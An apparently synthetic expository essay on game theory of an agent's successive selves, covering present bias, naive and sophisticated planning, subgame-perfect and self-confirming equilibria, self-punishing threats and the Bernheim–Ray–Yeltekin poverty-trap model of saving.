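# Games an agent plays with its own later instances, and how they settle into self-distrust

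## An agent as a series of players

An intrapersonal game models one agent over time as a series of players, one for each moment of choice. The players are the agent on Monday, the same agent on Tuesday, and so on. Each player is called an *instance* and chooses only once. It cannot choose for later instances, so it acts on what it expects them to do. Economists developed the model to study saving, procrastination and addiction. Philosophers use it to think about willpower and how a plan made today can influence what the agent does tomorrow.

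### Why theorists split one agent into many

Splitting an agent into a series of players is less artificial than it looks, because a person can abandon a plan made with full information even after learning nothing new. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed this for a person with a fixed stock of goods to consume over some period. The person chooses the schedule that looks best today and may revise it at any later date. Even if tastes and means turn out exactly as foreseen, the person will generally abandon the first schedule.

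A person's best plan can change over time when the discount on a future event depends on its distance from the present rather than its date. Strotz's example is a glass of champagne on 26 September. If the drinker cares about that day because it is his birthday, it carries the same weight in March as in August. If he gives it little weight because it is months away, the weight will probably rise as the day approaches. Every future event gets closer each day, so the relative weight of two events can change, and the best plan with it. Strotz wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals" and compared the person to a family of brothers in which the eldest divides the yearly proceeds of an estate. Everyone in the family knows that the eldest will die each year and that the next brother, who has other favourites, will take over.

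The description of an agent as a series of players is a claim about modelling. In *Putting Willpower into Decision Theory*, the philosopher Gold points out that one can accept it without accepting the metaphysical view that people consist of temporal parts. Choices happen at particular times, and an agent making a choice has a first-person view only of that time. Gold also thinks the model leaves out an agent with interests of its own that extend over the whole period.

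### Discounting, and how a plan reverses

An instance's *payoff* is the number it attaches to a whole course of events, seen from its own time step. Write u(t) for the reward that arrives at step t. Under *exponential discounting* the instance at step t adds up the rewards like this:

U(t) = u(t) + δ·u(t+1) + δ²·u(t+2) + …

Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the factor δ (delta), which lies between 0 and 1, so the relative value of two rewards one step apart is the same whether they are near or far. An agent with δ at 0.5 is very impatient and prefers a reward of 6 to a reward of 10 one step later, because the extra step reduces the 10 to 5. But it has that preference at every distance, so it never abandons a plan merely because time has passed. Strotz proved that, among discounts that depend on distance, only this constant-rate form guarantees that later instances will confirm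 the original plan.

*Present bias* adds one more discount, β (beta), which each instance applies to everything after its own time step:

U(t) = u(t) + β·[δ·u(t+1) + δ²·u(t+2) + …]

The weights now run 1, βδ, βδ², and so on, dropping sharply right after the present and then declining gently. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak devised the formula in 1968 to describe how one generation cares about the next. Laibson's 1997 paper *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* applied it to conflict within a single person, because it roughly fits psychologists' finding that animals and people discount steeply over short delays and mildly over long ones.

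Suppose β is 0.5 and δ is 1, and the agent must choose between a reward of 6 at step 5 and a reward of 10 at step 6. At step 1 both rewards lie in the future, so the agent halves both, compares 3 with 5, and plans to wait. At step 5 the smaller reward is immediate, so the agent halves only the larger one, compares 6 with 5, and takes the 6. Its preference has reversed only because time has passed. An agent is *time-inconsistent* if its later instances would rather depart from the plan that its earlier instances prefer.

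### Naive and sophisticated agents

Such an agent's behavior depends on whether it foresees the reversal. A *naive* agent wrongly expects to follow its plan, while a *sophisticated* agent predicts what its later instances will prefer when their turn comes.

Strotz, who wrote that a person who keeps repudiating his own plans "may learn to distrust his future behaviour", saw two ways for the sophisticated agent to respond. It can precommit, which means removing a later option or attaching a penalty to it. Strotz himself took his academic salary in twelve instalments when he could have had it in nine, and gave up the interest. He thought that people would bind themselves far more often if the future were certain; since it is not, they also pay to keep their options open. Where precommitment is impossible or too dear, there remains what he called *consistent planning*: the agent discards every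 plan that a later instance would abandon and chooses "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". (A later literature adds the personal rule, which an agent keeps because it expects one lapse to bring more.)

*Doing It Now or Later*, a 1999 paper by the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin, gives one example in which foresight helps and one in which it hurts. In the second, a filmgoer has a coupon for one film on one of the next four Saturdays. The films get better every week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13. As before, β is 0.5 and δ is 1.

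| Week | Value of going now | Value of waiting, as the naive agent sees it | Value of waiting, as the sophisticated agent sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6.5 (expects to see the last film) | 2.5 (expects to go in week 2) |
| 2 | 5 | 6.5 (expects to see the last film) | 4 (expects to go in week 3) |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 13 | no choice left | no choice left |

The naive agent waits in weeks 1 and 2 because it falsely believes it will hold out for the last film, then gives in at week 3. The sophisticated agent works backwards. The instance in week 3 will go, because 8 beats half of 13. The instance in week 2 expects this, so it compares 5 with half of 8 and would also go. The instance in week 1 expects that in turn, so it compares 3 with half of 5 and spends the coupon on the worst film of the four. Only the week 3 instance prefers going immediately to waiting for the last film.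 The first two would rather wait for it, but they choose to go because they correctly expect a later instance to give in.

In the companion example, the agent must skip one of the same four films to write a report. The naive agent puts the report off until the last Saturday and misses the best film. The sophisticated agent writes it in week 2 because it foresees that the instance in week 3 would put it off until the last Saturday.

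Whether the sophisticated filmgoer is worse off than the naive one depends on whose valuation counts, and according to the survey *Who Are I* (2021), there is no common standard for ranking the two types. But all four instances would rather have the agent see the last film than the first, so that comparison needs no common standard. This kind of waste is common. *Liberal parentalism*, by Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis, studies sophisticated agents who choose from a continuous range at each step and whose preferences may change along the way. It proves that, except for knife-edge combinations of preferences, whenever no choice is at the limit of its range, there is another course of action that at least one instance likes better and none likes less. Preferences that stay the same over time are one such exception.

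### Three notions of a stable outcome

Game theorists use two more terms to define exactly when expectations sustain one another. A *history* is the list of actions taken up to a given time step. A *strategy* specifies an instance's action for every history it might face, including those that will never occur. We assume for now that each instance knows the history. An agent with imperfect recall, whose instances cannot tell what earlier ones knew or did, needs separate treatment.

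Gold describes a pedestrian who wants to cross a two-lane street from east to west. The first instance either stays on the kerb or walks to the middle. If it walks, the second instance either goes on or turns back. Both instances have the same payoffs: 2 for reaching the west side, 1 for staying on the kerb, and 0 for walking to the middle and back.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no single instance can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. In the obvious equilibrium, the first instance walks and the second goes on. In another, the first stays, and the second would turn back if it ever found itself in the middle. The first has no reason to change, since walking out would bring it 0 and staying brings it 1. The second has no reason to change either, because it never reaches the middle and a different strategy would not affect the outcome. The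 two instances thus stay on the wrong side of the street even though they have exactly the same goal. This can be called a *self-distrusting equilibrium*, a stable outcome that is worse for the agent than another available one and in which each instance acts badly because of what it expects from the others.

*Subgame-perfect equilibrium* rules this out by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every history onward, whether or not that history occurs. If the second instance is in the middle of the street, it will go on, because a payoff of 2 is better than 0. The first instance can work this out, so it walks. In games with a last step, one finds such equilibria by reasoning backward, as the filmgoer did.

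Economists have disagreed about which standard suits a single agent. As *Who Are I* recounts, Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari argued in 1973 for testing a strategy only from the agent's actual starting point, while a definition dating back to Pollak's 1968 work tests it from every situation the agent might be in. In the pedestrian example, the first standard allows the agent to stay on the kerb for ever, but the second does not.

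*Markov-perfect equilibrium* is stricter still. It is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which every strategy depends only on the present state, meaning the facts about the past that still affect payoffs. *Markov Perfect Equilibrium* (Maskin and Tirole, 2001) makes this definition precise. Suppose that the pedestrian can either walk or run to the middle, and that this makes no difference to anything afterwards. Suppose also that the second instance no longer minds which side it ends up on, and goes on only if the first one walked. That strategy can be part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, since the second instance loses nothing either way, but it cannot be part of a Markov-perfect one, because it treats walking and running differently even though they lead to the same state. In longer games, an instance may respond to the past even when it is not indifferent between its options, because it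 expects still later instances to do the same.

Restricting strategies to depend only on the current state simplifies a model and excludes threats and rewards that depend only on what happened earlier. It can also exclude every equilibrium a game has. The economist Ray (2006), in *An Infinite Extensive Form*, works through an example, due to Peleg and Yaari, in which four instances eat a cake in turn. The game has equilibria in history-dependent strategies but no Markov equilibrium.

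### Testing one step at a time

An agent can depart from a long-term strategy in an enormous number of ways. It might change its action tomorrow, on every second day, or on some days only after certain histories. The *one-shot deviation principle*, which Ray traces to work by David Blackwell in 1965, makes it unnecessary to test them all. Under discounting, if the agent cannot gain after any history by changing its action at a single step and following the original strategy everywhere else, it cannot gain from a more elaborate departure either.

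Manea (2016) gives a short proof in *Single-Deviation Principle and Bargaining*. If some complicated departure did bring a gain, the agent could drop all the changes after some late date and still keep more than half of the gain, because discounting makes the distant future count for very little. The agent can then undo the remaining changes, which are finite in number, one step at a time, starting with the last. By assumption, a change at one step never helps, so undoing it cannot lower the payoff. Once all the changes are undone, the original strategy has a payoff at least as high as that of the shortened departure, which contradicts the gain.

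The first part of the proof requires that choices in the far future have little effect on the total payoff. Ray shows why with a game he calls "rather silly, but perfectly legitimate". One person chooses *a* or *b* at every step, forever, and receives 1 if she chooses *a* infinitely often and 0 otherwise. Always choosing *b* earns her 0, the worst possible result, but it passes the one-step test because switching to *a* once would not change her payoff.

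In an intrapersonal game, each instance chooses only once, so it can deviate only at a single step. A strategy for the whole agent is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium among its instances exactly when it passes the one-step test after every history. If the instances know the history, share the same exponential discounting of future rewards, and have bounded rewards, then any strategy that passes the test is also the best available. Under these conditions, a self-distrusting equilibrium cannot be subgame perfect.

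If any one of those conditions is missing, the guarantee no longer holds. In Ray's game all the instances want the same thing, and each is correct that its own *a* would achieve nothing while the others choose *b*. The filmgoer discounts, but its instances disagree. Using the coupon at the first chance passes the one-step test every week, although the instance in week 1 would value a joint decision to wait at 6.5, against the 3 that it gets. Waiting until the end requires three instances to wait, and the one in week 3 will not. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria*, a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, describes another pattern, in which an agent's instances punish themselves and the arrangement is still stable. The pedestrian on the kerb could dismiss its distrust by asking what its successor would really do in the middle of the street, but the filmgoer finds its distrust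 confirmed when it asks the same thing about week 3. When can every instance of an agent be right to distrust the others?

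## An agent kept in line by threats from its own future

An agent's instances can keep one another in a bad outcome even when they all want exactly the same thing and each correctly predicts what the others would do. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* presents a formal model of such an agent. Each instance chooses a mediocre action because later instances would punish a better one. The agent discounts exponentially, so its preferences never reverse as the filmgoer's did, and the bad outcome results only from what it expects of its later instances.

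### Instances as functions of the past

In the post's model, the agent chooses at every step from the same finite list of actions, each with a fixed reward. All instances share the same payoff, which is the discounted sum of the rewards received. Each instance is a function that takes the history so far and returns an action, and the agent is the list of these functions, one for each step. The first function receives the empty history. Each action is then added to the history, which goes to the next function.

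Each instance also has beliefs, which are probabilities for the functions its successors might be. From these beliefs and the history, the instance can calculate the expected total reward of each possible action.

In the post, an agent's *counterfactual agents* each differ from it in one function only. Wednesday's instance is a reward maximiser if, according to Wednesday's beliefs, no counterfactual agent with a different function for Wednesday has a higher expected reward than the actual agent. An agent whose instances are all reward maximisers is *locally rational*.

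Replacing Wednesday's function can change Thursday's action even though Thursday's function stays the same, because that function now receives a different history. Later instances can therefore deter earlier ones by reacting badly to certain histories. The test examines each instance only at the history the agent actually produces, so it does not check how Thursday's instance would act after a Wednesday that never happens. If all beliefs are correct, a locally rational agent is one whose instances are in Nash equilibrium, but they need not meet any stronger equilibrium condition.

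### A threat that holds

A small example shows how such an agent can get stuck. At every step, for ever, the agent chooses among three actions, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The discount factor is 0.9. Every instance chooses 1 if all earlier instances chose 1, and otherwise chooses 0. Every instance therefore knows that a single departure would lead all later instances to choose 0.

A reward of 1 at every step is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The other totals are calculated the same way.

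| What happens from now on | Rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Every instance plays 1 | 1, 1, 1, … | 10 |
| The present instance plays 2 and its successors punish it | 2, 0, 0, … | 2 |
| The present instance plays 0 and its successors punish it | 0, 0, 0, … | 0 |
| Every instance plays 2 | 2, 2, 2, … | 20 |

An instance that conforms gets 10, and one that departs gets at most 2. No instance can gain by changing only its own action, so the agent is locally rational, although it gets only half of the 20 it could have. No single instance can reach 20, because the others would have to change as well. If several instances in a row played 2 and the rest then carried out the threat, the first would gain only if at least seven took part. Its total would be about 9.4 with six and about 10.4 with seven.

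The threat works only if the agent gives enough weight to future payoffs. With a discount factor of δ, conforming is worth 1/(1 − δ) and departing is worth 2, so the threat deters departure if and only if δ is at least 1/2.

Above that, patience makes things worse, because a more patient agent has more to lose from endless punishment and will accept lower rewards to avoid it. Suppose the agent also has an action that gives a small reward c, and the rule requires that action at every step instead of the one that gives 1. Conforming is then worth c/(1 − δ), and an instance will conform as long as c is at least 2(1 − δ). With δ at 0.9, the threat can hold the agent to 0.2 per step, a tenth of the best reward. With δ at 0.99, that falls to 0.02, a hundredth of the best reward.

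In precommitment, an earlier instance puts pressure on a later one. The post's example is a person who wants to get up at six and sets alarms on several devices. In the threat example, the later instances put pressure on the earlier ones, even though none of them gains from it.

### Charlie and Dean

The post introduces its model with two people who see themselves as hard-working and go to bed too late. Charlie wants to go to bed early so that she can work well tomorrow. But she stayed up last night, got little done today, and would feel guilty about going to bed early after such a lax day. So she stays up again, works badly the next day, and is in the same position that evening. Dean also stays up late, but he does so because he doesn't believe his later instances will work hard even if he goes to bed early for their sake.

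The post likens Dean to the agent in the formal model that could play 2, since he also sees a better action and expects his successors to waste it. The comparison is loose, because the agent expects its successors to behave worse after a departure than they otherwise would, while Dean may just expect his to be lazy. But if tomorrow's Dean is rested and wants the same thing as tonight's Dean, it is hard to see why he would not work. Either tomorrow's Dean will want something else, or tonight's Dean is wrong to expect him not to work.

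Suppose going to bed early gives Charlie 1 unit of guilt and improves her next day by 3 units. With a discount factor of 0.9, the improvement is worth 2.7 tonight, so an instance that maximised the shared payoff would go to bed early. Charlie stays up only if the guilt exceeds 2.7 or if tonight's instance gives its own discomfort extra weight. In the second case, her instances no longer share a payoff, because tomorrow's Charlie would have wanted tonight's to accept the guilt and sleep.

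### What the punishing instance would prefer

The threat in the example fails because the next instance would not want to carry it out. Suppose some instance plays 2. The rule now tells the next instance and all later ones to play 0, which is worth nothing to any of them. If the next instance plays 2 instead, it gets 2, even if it expects every later instance to go on punishing. The rule is therefore not subgame perfect, and the threat is not a *credible punishment*, meaning a penalty that the later instance would want to carry out when called on to do so. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* raises the same doubt about whether its own agent's successors would really follow through on a threat of eternal punishment after an instance had defied it.

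When the players are different people, game theorists often strengthen a weak threat by also punishing anyone who fails to carry it out. The agent might try this too. After a departure, its instances would play 0 for a fixed number of steps and then return to playing 1. If any of them refused to punish, the count would start again.

Let P be the total the instance expects when a punishment begins. If it refuses and plays 2, it gets 2 immediately and the punishment begins one step later, so refusing is worth 2 + 0.9P. The instance will carry out the punishment only if P is at least that much, which means P must be at least 20. But 20 is the most the agent can get, so these instances would carry out a punishment only if it were as good as the best possible future, and such a punishment would not deter anyone.

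### Why shared goals lead to the best outcome

The same reasoning works for every rule the agent could follow, however complicated. If all instances see the whole history and share one exponentially discounted payoff with bounded rewards, the one-shot deviation principle already implies that every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the agent the best total available after every history. A direct proof shows more clearly what happens to the distrust. For simplicity, suppose the agent has finitely many actions at each step, as in the post's model.

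For any history h, V*(h) is the best total reward available from then on, and V(h) is the total that the instances' strategies produce. The difference between them is the shortfall at h. G is the smallest number that no shortfall exceeds, across all histories. Because rewards are bounded and later ones count for less, G is finite.

1. Take any history h, and let a be the first action of a best plan from there, with reward u. Then V*(h) = u + δ·V*(h, a), where (h, a) is the history h followed by the action a.
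2. The instance at h could play a. The strategies of its successors would then produce a total that falls short of the best by at most G.
3. By playing a, the instance would therefore get at least u + δ·[V*(h, a) − G], which equals V*(h) − δG.
4. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the instance cannot gain by changing its action, so it must already be getting at least that much. The shortfall at h is therefore at most δG.
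5. Since h could be any history, the largest shortfall is also at most δG. So G ≤ δG. Because δ is less than 1, this is possible only if G is 0.

In the threat example, the shortfall during a punishment is 20. Any punishing instance could reduce it to 18 by playing 2, even if its successors then behaved as badly as possible. If every instance would do so, no shortfall exceeds 18, and then any instance could reduce its own to 16.2. Each round of this reasoning lowers the maximum shortfall by a tenth, so after seven rounds it is about 9.6, which is less than the 10 that the agent accepts by conforming. The rule therefore fails if even seven successive instances would choose their best action after every history.

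The proof relies on each instance reasoning well and on all instances correctly predicting the same strategies, as they do in an equilibrium. The post describes its treatment of beliefs as incomplete, because its instances have beliefs about what their successors will do but not about what those successors will believe. It proposes basing the instances' predictions on *common knowledge of rationality*, which means that every instance maximises its expected reward, knows that the others do, knows that they know it, and so on. Economists have a theory of such layered beliefs. The version for a single agent should be simpler, according to the post, because the layers run only forward in time.

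Common knowledge of rationality would not be enough to free the agent in a game without a last step. An instance could reasonably play 0 if it expected its successors to reward a 0 with 2s for ever and to punish a 2 with 0s for ever. If an earlier instance expects all its successors to think this way after a departure, it expects each of them to play 0 in the hope of a reward that never comes, so it has good reason not to depart. Every instance maximises and believes that the others do, but their predictions of the future disagree. Backward reasoning rules this out in a game with a last step, because the last instance plays 2 whatever it believes.

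### Beliefs that the agent never tests

Predictions can also be wrong without any instance noticing. Suppose the later instances are sensible and would play 2 forever after a departure, but every instance believes its successors would play 0. Each instance then plays 1 and gets the total of 10 it expected. Because no instance departs, none finds out that its successors wouldn't carry out the threat.

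Game theorists call this a *self-confirming equilibrium*, which is a weaker standard than Nash equilibrium. Each player chooses its best action given its beliefs, and those beliefs fit everything it observes, but they may be wrong about situations that never arise. Here an instance that played 2 would actually get 20, so conforming is a mistake. The agent is still locally rational, because the post's definition judges each instance by its own beliefs. The agent in the threat example, by contrast, correctly believes that its successors would punish it. An observer who saw only the two agents' actions could not tell them apart, because both play 1 every time.

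How long the mistake lasts depends on how the agent treats uncertainty. Suppose an instance gives probability p to its successors all playing 2 after a departure, and otherwise expects endless punishment. Departing is then worth 2 + 18p on average. Conforming is worth 10, so departing is better only if p is above 4/9, and an instance that puts the chance at 40 percent will still conform. False distrust lasts longer when conforming is worth more. If the rule demanded 0.5 at each step instead of 1, conforming would be worth 5, and a chance above one in six would justify departing. At 0.2 per step, any chance at all would be enough.

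Caution makes it last even longer. Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2015), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty*, study players who dislike ambiguity, preferring known probabilities to unknown ones. A player who keeps using the same strategy in a stable environment learns how that strategy's payoffs are distributed, but not how the payoffs of unused strategies are. The more the player dislikes ambiguity, the less those other strategies appeal to it, and the larger the set of self-confirming equilibria becomes. Battigalli and colleagues call this a kind of "status quo bias". In the threat example, an extremely cautious instance would judge a departure by its worst possible result, which is 2. It would accept any rule that yielded more than 0.2 per step and would never learn whether the threat was real.

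A single departure can show whether the threat is real. If an instance plays 2 and its successor does the same, the agent learns that at least this successor does not punish. If the threat is real, however, the zeros go on for ever and the agent cannot undo the experiment. Agents also depart by accident. If each instance slips with a probability of 1 percent, the chance of at least one slip in a hundred steps is about 63 percent. A false belief about what follows a departure is therefore unlikely to last in an agent that makes mistakes or tries things out.

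An instance may not need to experiment. It knows its own goals, and if it knows that its successors share them, it can work out that they would have no reason to punish. False distrust can last only if the instance is unsure about its successors' goals or about whether they will act sensibly on them.

Experiments are less encouraging when the players want different things. *Self Confirming Equilibrium and Lucas Critique* illustrates this with a peasant who can either eat his corn, which is worth 1 to him, or plant it and harvest 4 units. After the harvest, a dictator can take either everything or 1 unit. If the peasant plants, the dictator does best by taking everything, so the peasant eats the corn and the dictator gets nothing. Both would be better off if the dictator could commit to the low tax, with the peasant keeping 3 units and the dictator getting 1. If the peasant planted as an experiment,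 he would lose his corn and confirm his suspicion. But if both players cared only about the total corn, the peasant could plant without knowing the tax, because the total would be 4 either way.

Learning from one's own behaviour can also correct mistakes about later actions. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) studies language models that learn to predict text and can then simulate agents. Because of how their training data is structured, these models can simulate agents that are systematically wrong about their own future actions. The paper argues that further training on the simulated agents' own behaviour often removes the error, and that common methods for turning predictive models into assistants include this kind of training. For the agent in the threat example, such training would help only if the data included some departures, because a record of only 1s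 contains no evidence about what would happen after a 2.

### When no single step matters

Instances with a shared goal and correct beliefs can still get stuck if the goal depends on infinitely many steps. In Ray's game, for example, they win the prize of 1 if and only if they choose a certain action infinitely often. The proof above fails for this game because the prize is worth the same however late the efforts come, so the last step gives only G ≤ G, which holds for any shortfall G.

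A small change to Ray's game makes even threats credible. Suppose each effort has a cost, which is 0.05 at the first step and shrinks by a tenth with each later step. All instances subtract the same costs from the same prize. Their rule is to make an effort at every step until one of them misses a step, and then never to make an effort again.

After a miss, an instance that made an effort would incur the cost without winning the prize, because its successors would do nothing. It therefore prefers to do nothing too, which makes the punishment credible. Before any miss, an instance that skipped its effort would lose the prize of 1 to save at most 0.5 in total costs, so it makes the effort. The rule is therefore subgame perfect, and the agent ends up with 0.5. It would have won the same prize at a cost of about 0.08 if it had made an effort only at every tenth step. Making no effort at all is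 also subgame perfect, and leaves the agent with nothing.

A finite target removes the problem in Ray's original game, where making an effort has no drawback. If the prize required a hundred efforts, an instance that found ninety-nine already made could win it by making one more. An instance that found ninety-eight could rely on the next one to finish, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier instance, back to the first. A person who skips exercise because one day makes no difference to her health is therefore in the position of Ray's player only if no finite number of days makes a difference either. For most human goals, some finite number of days does make a difference, though the effect of one day may be too small to notice.

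### Do agents carry out threats that hurt them?

The proof does not apply to an agent whose instances carry out their threats, because the punishing instances do not choose what is best for them. In the post's model, an instance is a function, and a function can return 0 after a departure. An earlier instance is right to conform if it knows that later ones will do this. Whether such an agent deserves attention depends on whether subgame perfection is a reasonable requirement, and the post argues that it is too strict.

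The post considers two ways to understand the standard. If the players fix their whole strategy at the beginning, the post argues, they might as well include threats, since they will never have an opportunity to reconsider them. The other possibility is that the players make threats and reconsider when someone ignores them, but the post objects that real people often do not reconsider. They have vengeful and punitive dispositions, and institutions such as prisons and schools build these in to a greater degree than a simple calculation of benefits would support. The post therefore calls for a notion of equilibrium that allows for some self-destructive behaviour, and suggests that a theory of the agent's identity might show which threats an agent can credibly make.

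The reply about fixed strategies is convincing when the players are opponents. Suppose the peasant could commit in advance to burning the harvest if the dictator tried to take it all. The dictator would then get nothing from the high tax and 1 from the low one, so she would choose the low tax and the peasant would keep 3 units. But an agent whose instances share a payoff has no opponent to deter. If it could fix its whole strategy at the beginning, it would choose to play 2 at every step and get 20. The threat in the example would only reduce this to 10.

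The evidence about punishment has a similar weakness, because the post's examples of vengeance, prisons and schools all concern people punishing others. A disposition to punish can benefit the punisher on balance if it deters others from doing harm, but in the threat example it deters the agent from doing what is best for itself. Someone might still acquire the disposition in dealings with others and then turn it on herself, as Charlie perhaps does when guilt keeps her up after a lax day. But the post gives no evidence that people keep punishing themselves to their own detriment when all their instances would rather stop.

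If the agent enjoys punishing, the threat can work, but only if its instances want different things. A punishing instance gives up a reward of 2, so its satisfaction must be worth at least 2 to it. If all instances count this satisfaction as part of their shared payoff, endless punishment is worth at least 20, as much as playing 2 for ever. An earlier instance would then have no reason to fear punishment and would depart. The threat works only if the punishing instance values its satisfaction and the earlier instance does not, in which case the agent is no longer an example of distrust among instances that agree.

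The post's objection is stronger as a point about prediction. Subgame perfection describes agents that reconsider at every step, which a person acting from habit or guilt may not do. Local rationality may better predict what she will do. She could still escape the pattern without new goals or outside help if one instance noticed, after a departure, that it would rather not punish. An agent whose instances disagree may be unable to escape this way, because present bias can make a later instance prefer to carry out the punishment.

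## A worker and a saver who give in to the present

A threat fails if the earlier instances can work out that no later instance will want to carry it out. With present bias, the punishment can be something the later instance enjoys but the earlier one wants to prevent, such as a day off or a spending spree, so the threat is credible. This disagreement between instances also lets plain distrust pass every test that the pedestrian's distrust failed.

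### Work that pays a day late

Suppose a worker decides each day whether to make an effort, which lowers that day's payoff by 1 and raises the next day's by 2. With δ at 0.9 and β at 0.5, today's instance multiplies tomorrow's payoff by 0.45, so the gain of 2 counts as 0.9. If no later instance works, an effort today is worth −1 + 0.9 = −0.1 to today's instance.

One strategy is never to work, whatever has happened before. An instance that expects its successors to follow this strategy gets −0.1 from working and 0 from skipping, so it skips. Since this is true after every history, "never work" is a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

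Another strategy is to work every day until someone skips, and then never to work again. After a skip, the instances are in the equilibrium just described, so each of them is willing to carry out the threat. Before any skip, an instance that works pays 1 today and expects a net gain of 1 on every later day, when a reward of 2 arrives and the next effort costs 1. Leaving out the reward for yesterday's effort, which arrives in any case, its payoff is:

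−1 + 0.5·(0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = −1 + 0.5·9 = 3.5

Skipping would bring it 0. "Always work, or never work again" is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium too.

The worker's preferences and circumstances are the same in both equilibria. Only the expectations differ, and every instance would prefer the equilibrium with work. "Never work" is thus a self-distrusting equilibrium, and thinking harder doesn't dispel it. Today's instance is right to predict that tomorrow's would skip work even after an effort today, because tomorrow's instance expects the day after to be idle too.

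Both equilibria exist if and only if β is between 1/9 and 5/9, so the present bias can be neither too weak nor too strong. A lone effort is worth −1 + 2βδ, and "never work" is an equilibrium if this is at most 0, which requires β to be at most 1/(2δ), or 5/9. Working every day is worth −1 + βδ/(1 − δ), which is at least 0 if β is at least (1 − δ)/δ, or 1/9. Below 1/9, even a lifetime of rewards is too little to make today's effort worthwhile.

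When β is above 5/9, an instance would work even if all its successors were idle, so "never work" is no longer an equilibrium and cannot serve as a threat. When β is 1, there is no present bias, and a lone effort is worth 0.8. All instances then want the same thing, so, by the earlier result for shared goals, working every day is the only subgame-perfect outcome.

A naive worker with β at 0.5 never starts, for a different reason. Without the extra discount, working every day is worth −1 + 9 = 8 from the day the work begins. To today's instance, starting tomorrow is worth 0.45 × 8 = 3.6, and starting today is worth 3.5. The difference of 0.1 equals the loss on a single effort. The naive worker skips today, believing it will start tomorrow, then makes the same comparison each day and ends up with nothing.

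### A penalty that the next instance enjoys

The threat of one extra idle day, rather than permanent idleness, is enough to keep the worker from lapsing. Suppose that after a lapse the next instance also takes the day off, and all later instances work. An instance that lapses can then expect two idle days followed by steady work, which is worth 0.5·0.81·8 = 3.24. Working is worth 3.5, so the instance works.

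The instance that imposes the penalty skips work today and expects all its successors to work, so it gets 3.6. It would get 3.5 by working, so it gladly imposes the penalty, which gives it exactly what the naive worker falsely hoped for. The instance that lapsed the day before would have preferred the punishing instance to work, because from a day earlier the effort and the reward are both in the future, and the reward outweighs the effort.

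With a stronger present bias, the penalty has to last longer, because each instance cares less about what its successors lose. One skipped day is enough if β is at least about 0.4, but the worker needs six if β is 0.2. These penalties are credible because an instance that worked during one would still lose more from the effort than it gained.

### A saver with a credit limit

The worker starts each day in the same position, except for a reward it can no longer affect, whereas a saver who overspends has less for later. In *Poverty and Self-Control*, a 2013 working paper published in a journal in 2015, Bernheim, Ray and Yeltekin studied what a present-biased person can achieve by making rules for herself.

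The person begins each period with wealth A, consumes part of it, and earns a fixed return on the rest. Her wealth includes the present value of her future income, but she cannot borrow against all of that income, so her wealth can never fall below a floor B. Nothing else in the model distinguishes rich from poor. Without the floor, she could scale any plan up or down with her wealth, and saving would be possible at every level of wealth or at none.

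Bernheim and colleagues interpret a personal rule as the path of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, an idea they take from the psychologist George Ainslie. They let the person's choices depend on the past in any way. If she breaks the rule, she moves to another equilibrium, which serves as the punishment. The amount she can make herself save therefore depends on the worst equilibrium she could credibly fall into.

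To compare punishments, they distinguish an instance's payoff from what they call the *value* of a course of action, which applies only δ and leaves out β. An instance that considers breaking the rule ranks the possible punishments by value, because they lie entirely in its future and β reduces them all equally. The instance that carries out a punishment judges it by payoff.

Suppose two courses of action give the punishing instance the same payoff, but one has more immediate consumption. That one must offer less later. Removing β gives the later losses more weight, so its value is lower. The most effective punishment therefore puts as much consumption as possible at the start.

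Bernheim and colleagues prove that the worst punishment has a "stick-and-carrot" form. The person goes on the largest credible spree for one period, then returns to roughly the best equilibrium available at her remaining wealth. The punishing instance is willing to spend that much because a good future follows. If that future were worse than necessary, she could combine a slightly larger spree with a better future, so the original spree would not have been the largest credible one. The future need not be good if the spree takes her wealth down to the floor.

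The worker's one-day penalty works the same way. The instance that carries out the penalty gets a payoff of 3.6, versus 3.5 for working, but the penalty's value is only 7.2, versus 8. The worker also has a harsher punishment, since an idle worker loses no wealth and "never work" remains credible forever.

### Why the poor saver cannot trust herself

A person close to the floor has little to lose from a spree, which suggests that she will find it harder to keep a rule than a rich person does. The paper's main result supports this for a person who can save at some levels of wealth but not at others. Below a lower threshold, every equilibrium leads her to run her wealth down to the floor, which the paper calls a poverty trap. Above a higher threshold, some rule allows her wealth to grow without limit.

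In the paper's computed example, the return is 30 percent per period, δ is 0.8, β is 0.4, and utility rises with the square root of consumption. Without present bias, the person would consume about 17 percent of her wealth each period and still end the period about 8 percent richer. With present bias, she cannot save below a certain level of wealth, whatever rule she adopts. Above that level she can, and the most attractive rules make her wealth grow without limit. Bernheim and colleagues chose these numbers to make the pattern easy to see, and report that more realistic ones give similar results.

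The same example shows that the simple explanation is incomplete. As wealth rises, the value of the worst equilibrium jumps upward at several points, so a person may face a milder punishment than someone slightly poorer. A proof of the result therefore cannot assume that punishments become steadily harsher with wealth.

The proof that a trap exists uses the floor. Suppose there were no trap, so that a person just above the floor could at least maintain her wealth. Since she must fail to save at some higher level, there is a highest level S up to which she can always maintain it. She can hold her wealth at S, so S can act as a new floor. Anything she could do just above the old floor, she can now do on a larger scale just above S. She can therefore also maintain her wealth a little above S, which contradicts the choice of S.

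Saving becomes possible further up because a person just above S can punish herself by dipping below S and then saving her way back. A person at the real floor has no such punishment because she cannot go below it. The stronger punishments available above S support more saving at higher levels of wealth.

Between the two thresholds, Bernheim and colleagues could not rule out that a person gains and loses the ability to save several times as her wealth increases, though they never found this in a computed example. In an earlier draft, *Self-Control, Saving, and the Low Asset Trap* (1999), Bernheim, Ray and Yeltekin relied on simulations alone and found a single threshold, at the lowest level of wealth that the person could maintain.

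### When a locked account does harm

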